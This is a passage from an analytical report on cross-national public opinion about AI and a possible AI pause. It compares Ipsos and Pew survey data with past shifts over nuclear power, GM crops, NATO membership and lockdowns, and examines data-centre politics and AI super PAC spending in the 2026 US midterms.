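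| Britain | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 2022–25 | +5 |
| Britain | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | 2023–26 | −8 |
| India | AI makes me nervous | 2024–25 | +14 |
| Britain | AI makes me excited | 2025–26 | −8 |

In 2025 Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of about 770 per country. With samples of that size, the margin of error on a change between two years is about 5 points before weighting. Britain's rise to 2025 could therefore be due to chance, but the other changes in the table are larger than the margin of error.

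The first four rows and the jump in nervousness can both be true. Across all the countries, nervousness rose from 39% to 52% between 2022 and 2025, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 59%. Many people seem to find AI both more useful and more alarming than they did before. A German who now sees more benefits in AI hasn't necessarily become less willing to restrict it.

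Germany and France started from a low level, though, and even after three years of catching up, people there were less optimistic in 2025 than people in parts of Asia and Latin America. The gap between countries can thus narrow while their ranking stays the same, which is easy to miss in a chart that covers a single year.

Opinion in India differed most from the overall trend. Nervousness there rose by 14 points in a year when the average for all countries rose by 2 or 3, so an event that affected every country equally can't be the reason. Excitement in India also rose, by 2 points. People there may have been paying more attention to AI and reacting more strongly in both directions, rather than turning against it.

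The comparison for Germany and France stops in 2025, just as British and American opinion was turning, but the international averages are some evidence of what happened next. Between 2025 and 2026, average excitement fell only from 53% to 51%, and average nervousness fell from 52% to 50%. If most countries had turned as sharply as Britain, where excitement fell by 8 points, average excitement would have dropped much further. The turn was probably confined to a minority of countries or offset by growing enthusiasm in others.

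Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries. But this grouping describes how worried people are, and these countries could have reached similar levels of worry at different times. There is good evidence of a shift in opinion in 2025–26 only for Britain and the United States, and even in the United States, answers to Pew's main question hardly changed.

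### How far to trust answers from China

China matters more to a pause than any other country outside the United States, and its public seems among the least likely to want one. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in each country were nervous about it. In China, 78% expected AI to help them get things done faster, compared with an average of 56%.

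There are two reasons to be cautious about the Chinese figures. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos supplied the figures for 2025 but may not have included them in its own published reports, so outsiders may find them harder to check. Online surveys in emerging economies can also include too many people who are young, urban and educated. Stanford HAI gives this warning about a different study, a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which more than 80% of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work. Differences between countries in that study remained after its researchers allowed for age and education, but any online survey in China could have the same sampling problem.

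Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, especially if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. Like a house effect, this pressure could inflate measured support for AI without affecting the trend, but only if it stayed constant. If the Chinese government promoted AI more heavily in 2025 than in 2022, some of the 9-point rise in perceived benefits could reflect what people felt they ought to say.

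Some evidence suggests that Chinese respondents don't just approve of everything. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China. It asked about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents who only wanted to please the authorities would have had little reason to make that distinction, unless officials had publicly made it first.

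Answers from China are therefore more useful for ranking options than for measuring how popular any of them is. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation. Because that finding compares two options, it deserves more weight than a high score for excitement. It would be rash to claim, on present evidence, that the Chinese public would either reject or welcome a pause.

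### The closest thing to one question for everyone

Opinion in different countries would be much easier to compare if pollsters asked the same pause question in each. Comparing answers to similar questions is a poor substitute. In one British poll, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, and in September 2026 Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. The questions, dates and methods all differed, and similar levels of concern don't show that opinion in the two countries had moved together.

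The nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues did use the same questions everywhere, and its results suggest that people in very different political systems can share a limit on what they want AI to do. The other countries were Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and as humans had less control. But the study had only one round, so it can't show change. Refusing to let a machine kill is also a far easier position to hold than asking companies to stop building better models.

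Jungherr and colleagues found that respondents who saw AI as risky were more willing to let armed forces use it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their own side needs. If the same reasoning applies to frontier AI, greater fear could increase support for racing as well as for pausing. However, the study shows only a correlation, and a question about military AI brings rivals to mind more directly than one about chatbots would.

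Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in 2025 and reports more people concerned than excited about the use of AI. Because it is a single snapshot, it provides another baseline but doesn't show whether opinion changed.

### A common shock or diffusion

Opinion in two countries can move together because each reacts separately to the same development (a common shock), or because a change in one country helps cause the change in the other (diffusion). For example, British people might worry about AI because they have used ChatGPT and read about its failures, or because they have heard that Americans are worried and that American politicians are taking the subject seriously.

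A simple equation shows why polls have trouble telling the two apart. For countries A and B,

change in B = b × S + d × (change in A) + e

where S is the size of the shared event, b is how strongly people in B react to it, d is how much a change in A affects B, and e covers everything particular to B, such as its job market. Suppose that worry rises by 10 points in A and 6 points in B. If a shared event of size 10 caused both rises, b is 0.6 and d is 0. If people in B were only following A, b is 0 and d is 0.6. Either way, a pollster who interviews people once a year records the same two numbers.

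The two versions make different predictions when something happens only in A. If an accident that people in B never hear about raises worry in A by another 10 points, the common-shock version predicts no change in B, while the diffusion version predicts a rise of another 6 points. In practice, few serious AI accidents would stay unknown abroad, so news of the accident would be a shock to B as well, even if the accident harmed only A.

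The jump around 2023 looks more like a common shock than diffusion. ChatGPT became available in many countries within a short time, so people could form a view by using it. Nervousness rose in the Ipsos average by about as much as concern rose in the United States, and Swiss opinion moved as Swiss newspapers filled with stories about AI. Diffusion can also happen quickly, though, and some of those stories were about American experts and their open letter. But a Swiss reader alarmed by the letter was reacting to the same event as American readers. This would be diffusion only if the Swiss reader was influenced by how Americans had responded.

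The turn in 2025–26 is harder to classify. If it was mainly confined to English-speaking countries, American worries could have spread to Britain through the shared language. People in both countries could equally have seen the same English-language reports of job losses and misbehaving AI agents, and Britain's growing concern about employment is a possible local cause. Quinnipiac measured the American rise between April 2025 and March 2026, and ONS measured the latest British one between August 2025 and June 2026. Each pollster's surveys were too far apart to show which country moved first.

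Opinion could also spread through governments, if people come to see a restriction as reasonable after another country adopts it. This should depend on whether they trust that country. In Pew's 25-country survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI. By that measure, a European restriction would be a more persuasive example abroad than an American or Chinese one, although respondents were asked about competence at regulating, not whether they would want to copy the result.

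How much people trust their own government may influence what they ask for when the same shock hits several countries. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. People in Singapore who are nervous about AI may be content to leave it to officials. Nervous Americans might prefer a simple halt that requires less trust in regulators, or they might doubt that their government could manage a halt either.

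Monthly surveys in several countries would show which country moved first. Morning Consult, a polling company, already runs such surveys about brands, with 700 to 5,000 interviews per brand in each country every month. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined, even as more people used AI. Asking about a pause every month could show whether British support rose at the same time as American support or a few months later. Even a consistent delay would not prove that opinion spread from one country to the other, since people in one country may simply react more slowly to the same news. But if support rose in Britain first, that would rule out the idea that Britons were following Americans.

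## Earlier cases: nuclear power, modified crops, NATO membership and lockdowns

People who expect a sudden turn against AI usually cite four earlier shifts: nuclear power after Fukushima, modified crops in Europe, NATO membership for Finland and Sweden, and the Covid lockdowns. Each involved several countries at once, so we can compare the countries that shifted with those that did not.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

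On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Explosions followed, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Two months later, Ipsos asked 18,787 adults in 24 countries whether they supported nuclear power, according to Our World in Data's *Public opposition to nuclear energy production* (2017). The Conversation's *Fukushima’s positive legacy* puts opposition in that poll at 62%. DW's *Chain reaction* (2011) names India, the United States and Poland as the only exceptions to a consensus for cleaner and safer sources of power. But only a quarter of opponents gave Fukushima as their reason, according to the pollster's article in HuffPost UK, *After Fukushima Public Opinion is Still Unclear on Nuclear Power*. That is about 15% of everyone interviewed.

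The polling firm GlobeScan asked the same question in 2005 and again between July and September 2011, which lets us measure the change in opinion. People could choose to build more nuclear plants, keep the existing ones without building more, or close them all as soon as possible. The figures below come from GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011), some of them calculated by adding or subtracting the published figures. "Opposed to new plants" combines the second and third answers.

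| Country | Close all plants, 2005 | Close all plants, 2011 | Opposed to new plants, 2011 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26% | 52% | 90% | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| France | 16% | 25% | 83% | Planned to rely less on nuclear power, then dropped the plan |
| Britain | 23% | 15% | 59% | Kept its plans for new plants and began building one |
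| United States | 20% | 14% | 58% | Licensed new reactors in 2012 |

In Britain and the United States, fewer people wanted to close existing nuclear plants after Fukushima, the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, than in 2005. GlobeScan's chairman called the lack of impact in these two countries noteworthy. His description fits support for building more plants, which went from 40% to 39% in the United States and from 33% to 37% in Britain, a rise that could be chance. But American opposition to new plants rose from 49% to 58%, because most people who had given no view in 2005 chose to keep the existing plants without building more.

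Anything that happened between 2005 and 2011 could have contributed to these changes. GlobeScan interviewed Germans from 8 to 27 July, after their parliament had voted to abandon nuclear power, so some of the 52% may have been following the government.

Two peer-reviewed studies examined the accident's effect on public opinion. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) used a poll of 23,331 people in 41 countries, taken in the weeks after the accident. Respondents gave their current view of nuclear power and the view they remembered holding before the earthquake. Support fell from 51% to 46.5%, with national changes ranging from almost nothing in Spain to a fall of 19 points in Iraq.

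Latré and his colleagues then looked for national features that predicted how far support fell. Whether a country had nuclear plants, how much it relied on them and how free its press was made no significant difference. Support fell more in countries close to Japan, but that result disappeared when China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam were excluded. It also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but only because of China and Russia. These features helped explain how popular nuclear power was in each country, but hardly explained how much opinion changed.

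Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, distrusted memories of past opinions and used polls taken before and after the accident. They measured acceptance as

acceptance = share in favour / (share in favour + share opposed)

Support fell by about 0.1 on average across 23 countries, equivalent to a drop from 55% to 45% among people with a view. Bauer and his colleagues think people exaggerate how much they have changed their minds, but this fall, which relies on people's memories, is smaller than the one in the other study. The two studies cover different countries and Bauer's excludes the undecided, so comparing them doesn't show how far memory misleads.

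Their best predictor was how a country had reacted to the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Across 11 countries, the two reactions correlated at 0.84. With so few countries, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.96, and Italy, which had the largest fall both times, may account for much of the correlation. Still, the result suggests that people interpret a distant accident through beliefs about the technology that are already common in their country.

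### Why Germany closed its plants

The swing in opinion can't explain the German decision by itself. Opposition to new plants rose by 17 points in both Germany and France, but France kept its reactors.

Three things made it easier for Germany to close its nuclear plants. First, nuclear power supplied a little over a fifth of its electricity, compared with 76% in France. Second, a phase-out law had existed since 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before the Fukushima accident, so closing the plants meant returning to a policy that officials and companies had already planned for. Third, the Greens and the Social Democrats had long opposed nuclear power, and two weeks after the accident the Greens won enough votes to lead the state of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold for almost 60 years. Merkel had already suspended the postponement on 14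 March and announced a temporary shutdown of the oldest reactors the next day, before any careful poll could have measured the accident's effect.

Before Fukushima, Britain's main parties had agreed that new nuclear plants would help replace old power stations and cut carbon emissions. Opponents of nuclear power had no governing party ready to act for them, and there was no large swing in public opinion that they could use to persuade one.

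Switzerland also decided not to replace its reactors at the end of their lives, and Italians voted in a referendum against returning to nuclear power. But six months after the accident, DW still described Germany as the only country to have abandoned the technology.

The change in opinion after Fukushima faded at different speeds. In Sweden, support for nuclear power fell by 15 to 20 points at first, but the main academic survey later that year found it only 6 points down. The Conversation reported that attitudes in many countries were still hardened against nuclear power two years after the accident. In the United States, Gallup recorded its lowest support for nuclear power in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when energy was cheap. Support then recovered strongly.

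Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then made energy supplies a more urgent worry than reactor safety. In May 2022 Nuclear News reported in *Poll* that 60% of Finns viewed nuclear power positively, a record, up from 49% a year earlier. Finland's energy trade association had paid for the survey. In Germany, a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 found that 59% thought closing the country's nuclear plants was a mistake. The last three closed that month anyway, under a policy that earlier public alarm had helped to produce.

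### Modified crops in Europe and the United States

No single accident turned Europe against genetically modified (GM) food, but two scandals unrelated to genetic modification gave Europeans reason to doubt officials who told them that a food was safe. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn. In 1999 Belgium found dioxin, a poison, in chicken feed.

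The European Union's Eurobarometer survey measured support for GM food in 1996 and 1999. Among people with a settled view, support fell from about two-thirds to just under half in Britain, and from just over half to about a third in France. Each drop was roughly 20 points in three years, or 0.5 points a month, which is slower than the American rise in concern about AI in early 2023.

Policy moved faster. European governments approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products. Meanwhile, American farmers had planted modified varieties on more than half of their soya fields by 2000.

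Food scares are part of the explanation, but the United States had one too. In September 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animal feed, in supermarket taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Unlike the European scandals, this one involved a modified crop, yet the American government didn't restrict modified food in general. The difference may be that investigators could not confirm that StarLink had made anyone ill, whereas mad cow disease had killed people.

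Americans also trusted their regulators more. *Worlds Apart?*, published in Science in 1999 by Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, found that large majorities of Americans believed what the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration said about modified food, while few Europeans named public authorities as their most trusted source. Americans and Europeans were asked different questions, so the true gap in trust was probably smaller than these figures suggest. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the difference in attitudes, since Europeans did at least as well as Americans on basic biology questions.

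Trust explains opinion better than it explains policy, because most Americans opposed modified food too. In 2001, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found 58% against its introduction. The main difference was who could stop it. New crops in Europe needed the approval of a large majority of governments, so a few could block them, and in June 1999 five governments announced that they would. Green parties had recently joined the governments of France and Germany. European opponents only had to prevent a decision, and the largest companies that stood to lose were American. In the United States, regulators had decided in 1992 that most modified foods needed no special approval, so opponents had to win a new law against farmers who were already growing the crops and an industry based at home.

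Europe's example influenced other countries, partly through trade. Some African governments hesitated to accept modified grain because they feared losing European customers, and Japan introduced compulsory labels for modified food. The United States did not follow Europe, and complained to the World Trade Organization about its restrictions in 2003.

This change lasted longer than the reaction to Fukushima. In 2010 Eurobarometer still found three opponents of GM food for every supporter. In 2015 the European Union let member states ban the growing of modified crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. In the United States, opposition had fallen to 46% by 2006. Europeans had little reason to reconsider, since they rarely saw modified food in the shops and nobody was offering them a modified product that was cheaper or better.

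### NATO membership in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Finland and Sweden, neither of which belonged to NATO, applied to join together 83 days later.

The monthly polls show how quickly opinion moved. The Finnish figures for January and February come from Stars and Stripes (2022). The March figures come from two pollsters and are reported in Haavisto (2022), *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns*, and Brink News, *Finland’s Support for NATO Soars*. *Finns join NATO as one* (Larros and Metelinen, 2023) gives the last two figures. The Swedish figures come from the polling firm Novus, which asked the same question almost every week and published the results in a series of short reports, *Synen Nato* (2022). The highest figure for May appears in *Jordskred i svensk Nato-opinion efter Rysslands invasion av Ukraina* (Bjereld and Oscarsson, 2023),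 a study by two political scientists.

| 2022 | Finns in favour of joining | Swedes in favour of joining |
|---|---|---|
| January | Under 33% | 37% |
| Late February | 53% | 41% |
| March | 60–62% | 43–49% |
| April | 74% | 45–54% |
| May | 76% | 48–58% |

The Finnish figures mix three pollsters, but a series from a single pollster shows a similar rise. EVA, a Finnish think tank, found 26% in favour of NATO membership in autumn 2021 and 60% in early March 2022, a rise of 34 points. In Sweden, the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg found a rise of 35 points, from 29% in autumn 2021 to 64% a year later. Jansson and Lundin (2024), in *Opinion on NATO*, describe the Swedish rise as the largest year-to-year change the institute has measured.

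Politicians' earlier refusals were a poor guide to their later positions. In November 2021 the Swedish defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, guaranteed his party congress that he would never take part in an application to join NATO. He later said that he changed his mind on the morning of 11 April 2022. But four Swedish parties had already adopted membership as their policy by 2015, and support had risen after Russia seized Crimea.

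### Whether Finland changed Sweden

Finnish support for joining NATO passed 60% while the Swedish government was still ruling out an application, so Finns did not need a Swedish example. The Swedish polls are harder to interpret, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a shock to both countries and Swedes could also have been reacting to Finland's response.

Swedish support for joining NATO rose in two stages. It first jumped after the invasion. On 8 March Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson said that an application would destabilise Europe further, and by about 20 March support had fallen from 49% to 41% in one pollster's series, a larger drop than chance would explain. Support began to rise again in April, after the Finnish prime minister, Sanna Marin, said that Finland must soon decide whether to apply.

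Novus also asked Swedes whether they would want to join NATO if Finland did. On 23 March, 63% said they would, while 43% wanted to join without that condition. By mid-April the first figure had barely changed, at 64%, but the second had risen to 51%. Novus attributed the rise to a visit to Stockholm by Marin, which many Swedes took as a sign that Finland would apply. A week earlier, Novus had predicted that a clear majority would support joining if Finland applied. At the end of May, after both countries had applied, 60% of Swedes supported the application (Novus, 2022).

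Two months ahead, answers to the conditional question came within 4 points of the eventual result, although people are often bad at predicting their own reactions. This is unusually good evidence that one country's decision moved opinion in another. The weekly changes are weaker evidence. Support rose 6 points around Marin's visit, but it also fell 6 points between 27 April and 3 May, when nothing comparable had happened to discourage people.

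Swedes may also have followed their own politicians. Among supporters of the governing Social Democrats, who reversed their position in May, approval of NATO membership rose from 19% to 63% over the year. But approval also rose among supporters of the two parties that remained opposed, from 11% to 20% in the Left Party and from 9% to 34% among the Greens, so party loyalty can't explain the whole increase.

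Finland's decision to join NATO changed Sweden's own position. The two countries had planned their defence together, and once Finland joined, Sweden would be outside the alliance while nearly all its partners in the region were members. Swedish Social Democrats said that Finland had presented them with a fait accompli. A neighbour's decision had not always had this effect. Some years before the invasion, only 28% of Finns said they would want to join NATO if Sweden did, according to the Atlantic Council's *Survey*. Finland's choice persuaded many Swedes in 2022 because Russia had just made the question urgent.

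Opinion moved in NATO countries too. The alliance's own survey in April 2022 found that an average of 72% of people in member states would vote to stay, which University of Helsinki (2023) calls historically strong. But Austria, another neutral country, saw no such swing. A poll that spring found about 14% of Austrians in favour of joining and 75% against. Austrians had seen the same war, but their country had no border with Russia, and no neighbour was about to join NATO and leave it as the exception.

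So far the change has mostly lasted. *Ur askan i elden* (Widmalm and Persson, 2026) reports that 62% of Swedes had a positive view of NATO in 2022, 55% in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. In Finland, EVA's *Alliance Under Scrutiny* (2025) found 66% in favour of membership, down 5 points in six months. Another survey found 73% in favour in 2026, down 10 points in two years. The University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system* links that fall to doubts about the United States.

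Support is weaker when the question mentions a sacrifice. In Sweden, 89% agree that their country should defend an ally under attack. But when Widmalm and Persson's survey named individual allies, the share of those who answered who would not send soldiers was 40% for the United States, 48% for Hungary and 64% for Turkey.

### Lockdowns in 2020

China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Italy confined its whole population on 9 March, Spain followed on 14 March, France on 17 March and Britain on 23 March. By early April, governments had ordered or asked about half of the world's people to stay at home.

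No useful figure exists for public opinion before the lockdowns, because hardly anyone had thought to ask whether a government should close most of the economy. Support was overwhelming once governments had acted. A YouGov poll on the day after the British announcement found about nine in ten people in favour. Governments mostly led and the public followed, or at least approved of rules already in place.

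Of these cases, lockdowns also provide the best evidence that governments copied one another. In a 2020 article in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues studied when the mostly rich OECD countries closed schools, banned gatherings and restricted movement. About four-fifths adopted the same kinds of measures within two weeks in March. The number of other countries that had already acted, especially nearby ones, predicted a government's timing better than its own country's cases, deaths or hospital capacity. Democracies were slower to start but responded more to what other countries did.

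Copying is hard to prove from timing, however. The virus reached neighbouring countries at about the same time, and a government that watched Italian hospitals fill up could have been learning about the disease rather than the policy. The study controlled for recorded cases and deaths, but officials knew that little testing was being done in early March.

One participant's account supports the idea that an example changed what seemed possible. Neil Ferguson, whose team at Imperial College London modelled the epidemic for the British government, told The Times that December that he and others had assumed no European government could get away with a lockdown like China's, until Italy imposed one. By his account, Italy's lockdown persuaded experts because Italy was a democracy like their own, after China's had failed to persuade them for six weeks. Sweden had the same examples but never ordered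 people to stay at home.

Support later fell unevenly. In England, about seven in ten people backed the second lockdown in the autumn, well below the spring figure, but more than eight in ten backed the third in January 2021, when infections were soaring. In the United States, a survey by the health research organisation KFF in late April 2020 found that about eight in ten people thought the restrictions were worth it. But Republicans were already about 30 points less likely than Democrats to say so, and most states ended their orders within two months. By the autumn of 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that limited the powers of health officials. The lockdowns had made another one harder to impose in those states, and people who oppose an early AI pause fear that it would likewise make a later pause harder to impose.

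### Choosing cases that succeeded

All four cases became famous because something changed, so they can't show how often alarm leads to a restriction.

The multi-country polls are a better guide than Germany alone, because GlobeScan chose its countries before anyone knew what they would do. It had earlier figures for eight countries with nuclear plants, and opposition to new plants rose sharply in five of them: Germany, France, Japan, Mexico and Russia. Of those five, only Germany gave up nuclear power for good. Japan shut down its reactors for safety checks but later restarted some. One in five is therefore a rough starting estimate of how often a sharp rise in opposition is followed by an exit, though five countries are too few for a reliable rate and they all reacted to the same accident.

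Some disasters barely shift opinion even in the country where they happen, or shift it only briefly. Bauer and his colleagues cite research showing that American support for nuclear power had been falling since the mid-1970s, and that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania reinforced the trend. The accident is nonetheless often described as the end of the country's enthusiasm for nuclear power. In France and Sweden, support rose after the accident.

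The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 is closer to what supporters of an AI pause hope for, because the American government responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Pew Research Center found that support for more offshore drilling fell from 63% before the spill to 44% in June. The government lifted the moratorium early, in October, and by the following March support had risen to 57%. Latré and his colleagues cite a study by Bishop which found that people in regions dependent on the oil industry became more favourable to drilling after the spill, so an accident that threatens an industry can lead the people who depend on it to defend it.

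### Where AI differs

The restrictions that lasted demanded little of the voters who wanted them, or seemed to at the time. Europeans could refuse genetically modified food and keep eating what they always had, and Germans could expect wind, sun and gas to replace nuclear power, which supplied a fifth of their electricity. An AI pause would likewise leave people with the systems they already use, but it would interrupt an investment boom in the United States, and in that respect American voters are more like voters in the oil regions than like European shoppers.

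In most of these cases, governments also had a usable policy available. Germany had its old phase-out law, European governments could withhold approvals, and Finland and Sweden could apply to an alliance that wanted them. Lockdowns were the exception, since many governments improvised them, though they already had emergency powers. No country has an equally well-tested procedure for halting the training of AI systems and verifying that it has stopped.

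The largest difference between these cases and an AI pause is how much a country gains by acting alone. Germany removed the risk of a German reactor accident whatever France did, and a lockdown slowed infections at home even if other countries stayed open. A country that paused AI by itself would still be exposed to what its rivals build, so voters have a reason to hesitate that they did not have with the nuclear phase-out in 2011 or lockdowns in 2020.

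The NATO case, which has the fastest and best-measured swing of the four, may even suggest that a shock could turn opinion against a pause. Finns and Swedes were arming themselves against a rival that had frightened them, rather than giving up something dangerous. A similar shock in AI, such as a Chinese system breaking into American military networks, could move opinion just as quickly towards building faster.

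## Whether governments and candidates followed opinion

In the autumn of 2026 the American, British and Chinese governments talked about keeping AI under human control, but none endorsed a pause. American candidates responded more directly to public unease, but mostly by opposing data centres, which voters in some towns had the power to restrict.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) lists 256 House seats for the Democrats and 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centres.

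Few voters named AI as their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll that let voters answer in their own words, in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that, after the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found AI at the bottom of its list of what had driven people's votes, with 1%.

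*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The 1% is still a better guide to salience, because a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important, and a question about AI reminds people of the subject. The 56% suggests that many voters had a view on AI that fitted the choice they were making anyway.

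A small group can still matter if it votes on one issue. Hashim and his colleagues quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favour AI safety rules, as saying that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have had such voters for decades. But voters like these could have had only a limited effect over AI in 2026. If 1% of voters switched from one party to the other because of AI, the gap between the candidates would change by 2 percentage points, enough to decide only a close race.

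Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the morning after the vote that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right, since an issue can add to general discontent without deciding many votes by itself.

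### Candidates ran against data centres

Politicians treated the issue as more important than these polls suggest. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races running advertisements against technology companies or data centres. A group backed by President Trump used the same tactic, attacking Democrats over their own links to data centres. Warnings of catastrophe were much rarer, though one advertisement in Montana showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saying that AI might cause human extinction.

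Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". A candidate can therefore take such a position and win, even in Texas. But the position may not have decided either race, because voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, and Democrats did well almost everywhere.

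Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, noticed that two incumbent governors, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their private polling.

The clearest results came from local ballots. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 supporting their construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio. Some towns there banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some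 of the measures in Illinois were only advisory.

The 40 out of 41 result overstates how widespread the opposition is, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents are already fighting a project. Polls of wider populations are a better guide. In June, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 60% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and in October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new ones. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local results. Local law on data centres therefore followed opinion where voters could decide directly.

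### Why a vote against a data centre is not a vote for a pause

Opponents of data centres in Quinnipiac's poll mentioned electricity costs, water use and noise, and Trapnell also lists the amount of land taken up. These are objections to having a data centre nearby. Residents would still have them if the building only streamed films, but would not have them about a frontier model trained 1,000 miles away.

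Opposition to data centres depends heavily on where they would be built. Huang (2026), in *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites recent polls in which just over 40% of American voters opposed new data centres in the country, while more than 70% opposed them in nearby communities. Huang doesn't name the polls, so the exact figures deserve caution. But if the gap is anywhere near 30 points, many people who oppose a local data centre would accept one elsewhere, a distinction that someone who wants to stop frontier AI has no reason to make.

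Still, some of the opposition seems to be about AI. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Telling them that data centres support Netflix and satellite navigation did little to win them over, because those services already worked. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings. Mamo heard from voters who were "mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster" rather than angry about any one thing AI had done. Their complaint is closer to wanting a slowdown than a complaint about water is, but the evidence for it is one adviser's conversations in a few states.

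The effects also differ. Newton points out that companies can put their data centres in other states or countries, so a town's ban mostly changes where the computing happens. Many bans together could do more. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Such a shortage might slow frontier AI even if nobody had voted for a slowdown. But companies would keep the computers they already have and could use more of them for training and fewer for customers. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts thought spending on AI would remain strong in 2027, so investors were apparently not expecting a halt either.

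### What the campaign money bought

Legislators may avoid a popular measure if they expect an industry to spend heavily against them. The midterms were the first general election to test that threat for AI. Most of the spending came from super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 seats according to one tracker, cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and $72.3 million according to another, used by Gage. Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards or oppose the industry's influence.

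| Campaign group | Main backers | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Its candidates in Gage's three competitive races lost; most of its wins were in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | The four Democrats Gage names won; four of the five Republicans lost |
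| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All 10 of the candidates they opposed lost |

Party explains most of the industry's apparent defeat in the table. Public First supported candidates in both parties who were open to AI safety rules, and its Democrats won while nearly all its Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding openness to such rules, those Republicans should have had some protection. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Gage warns that the record of the groups in the last row is also hard to separate from the national swing, because most of their targets were Republicans. One target, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat and also lost, but that is a single race.

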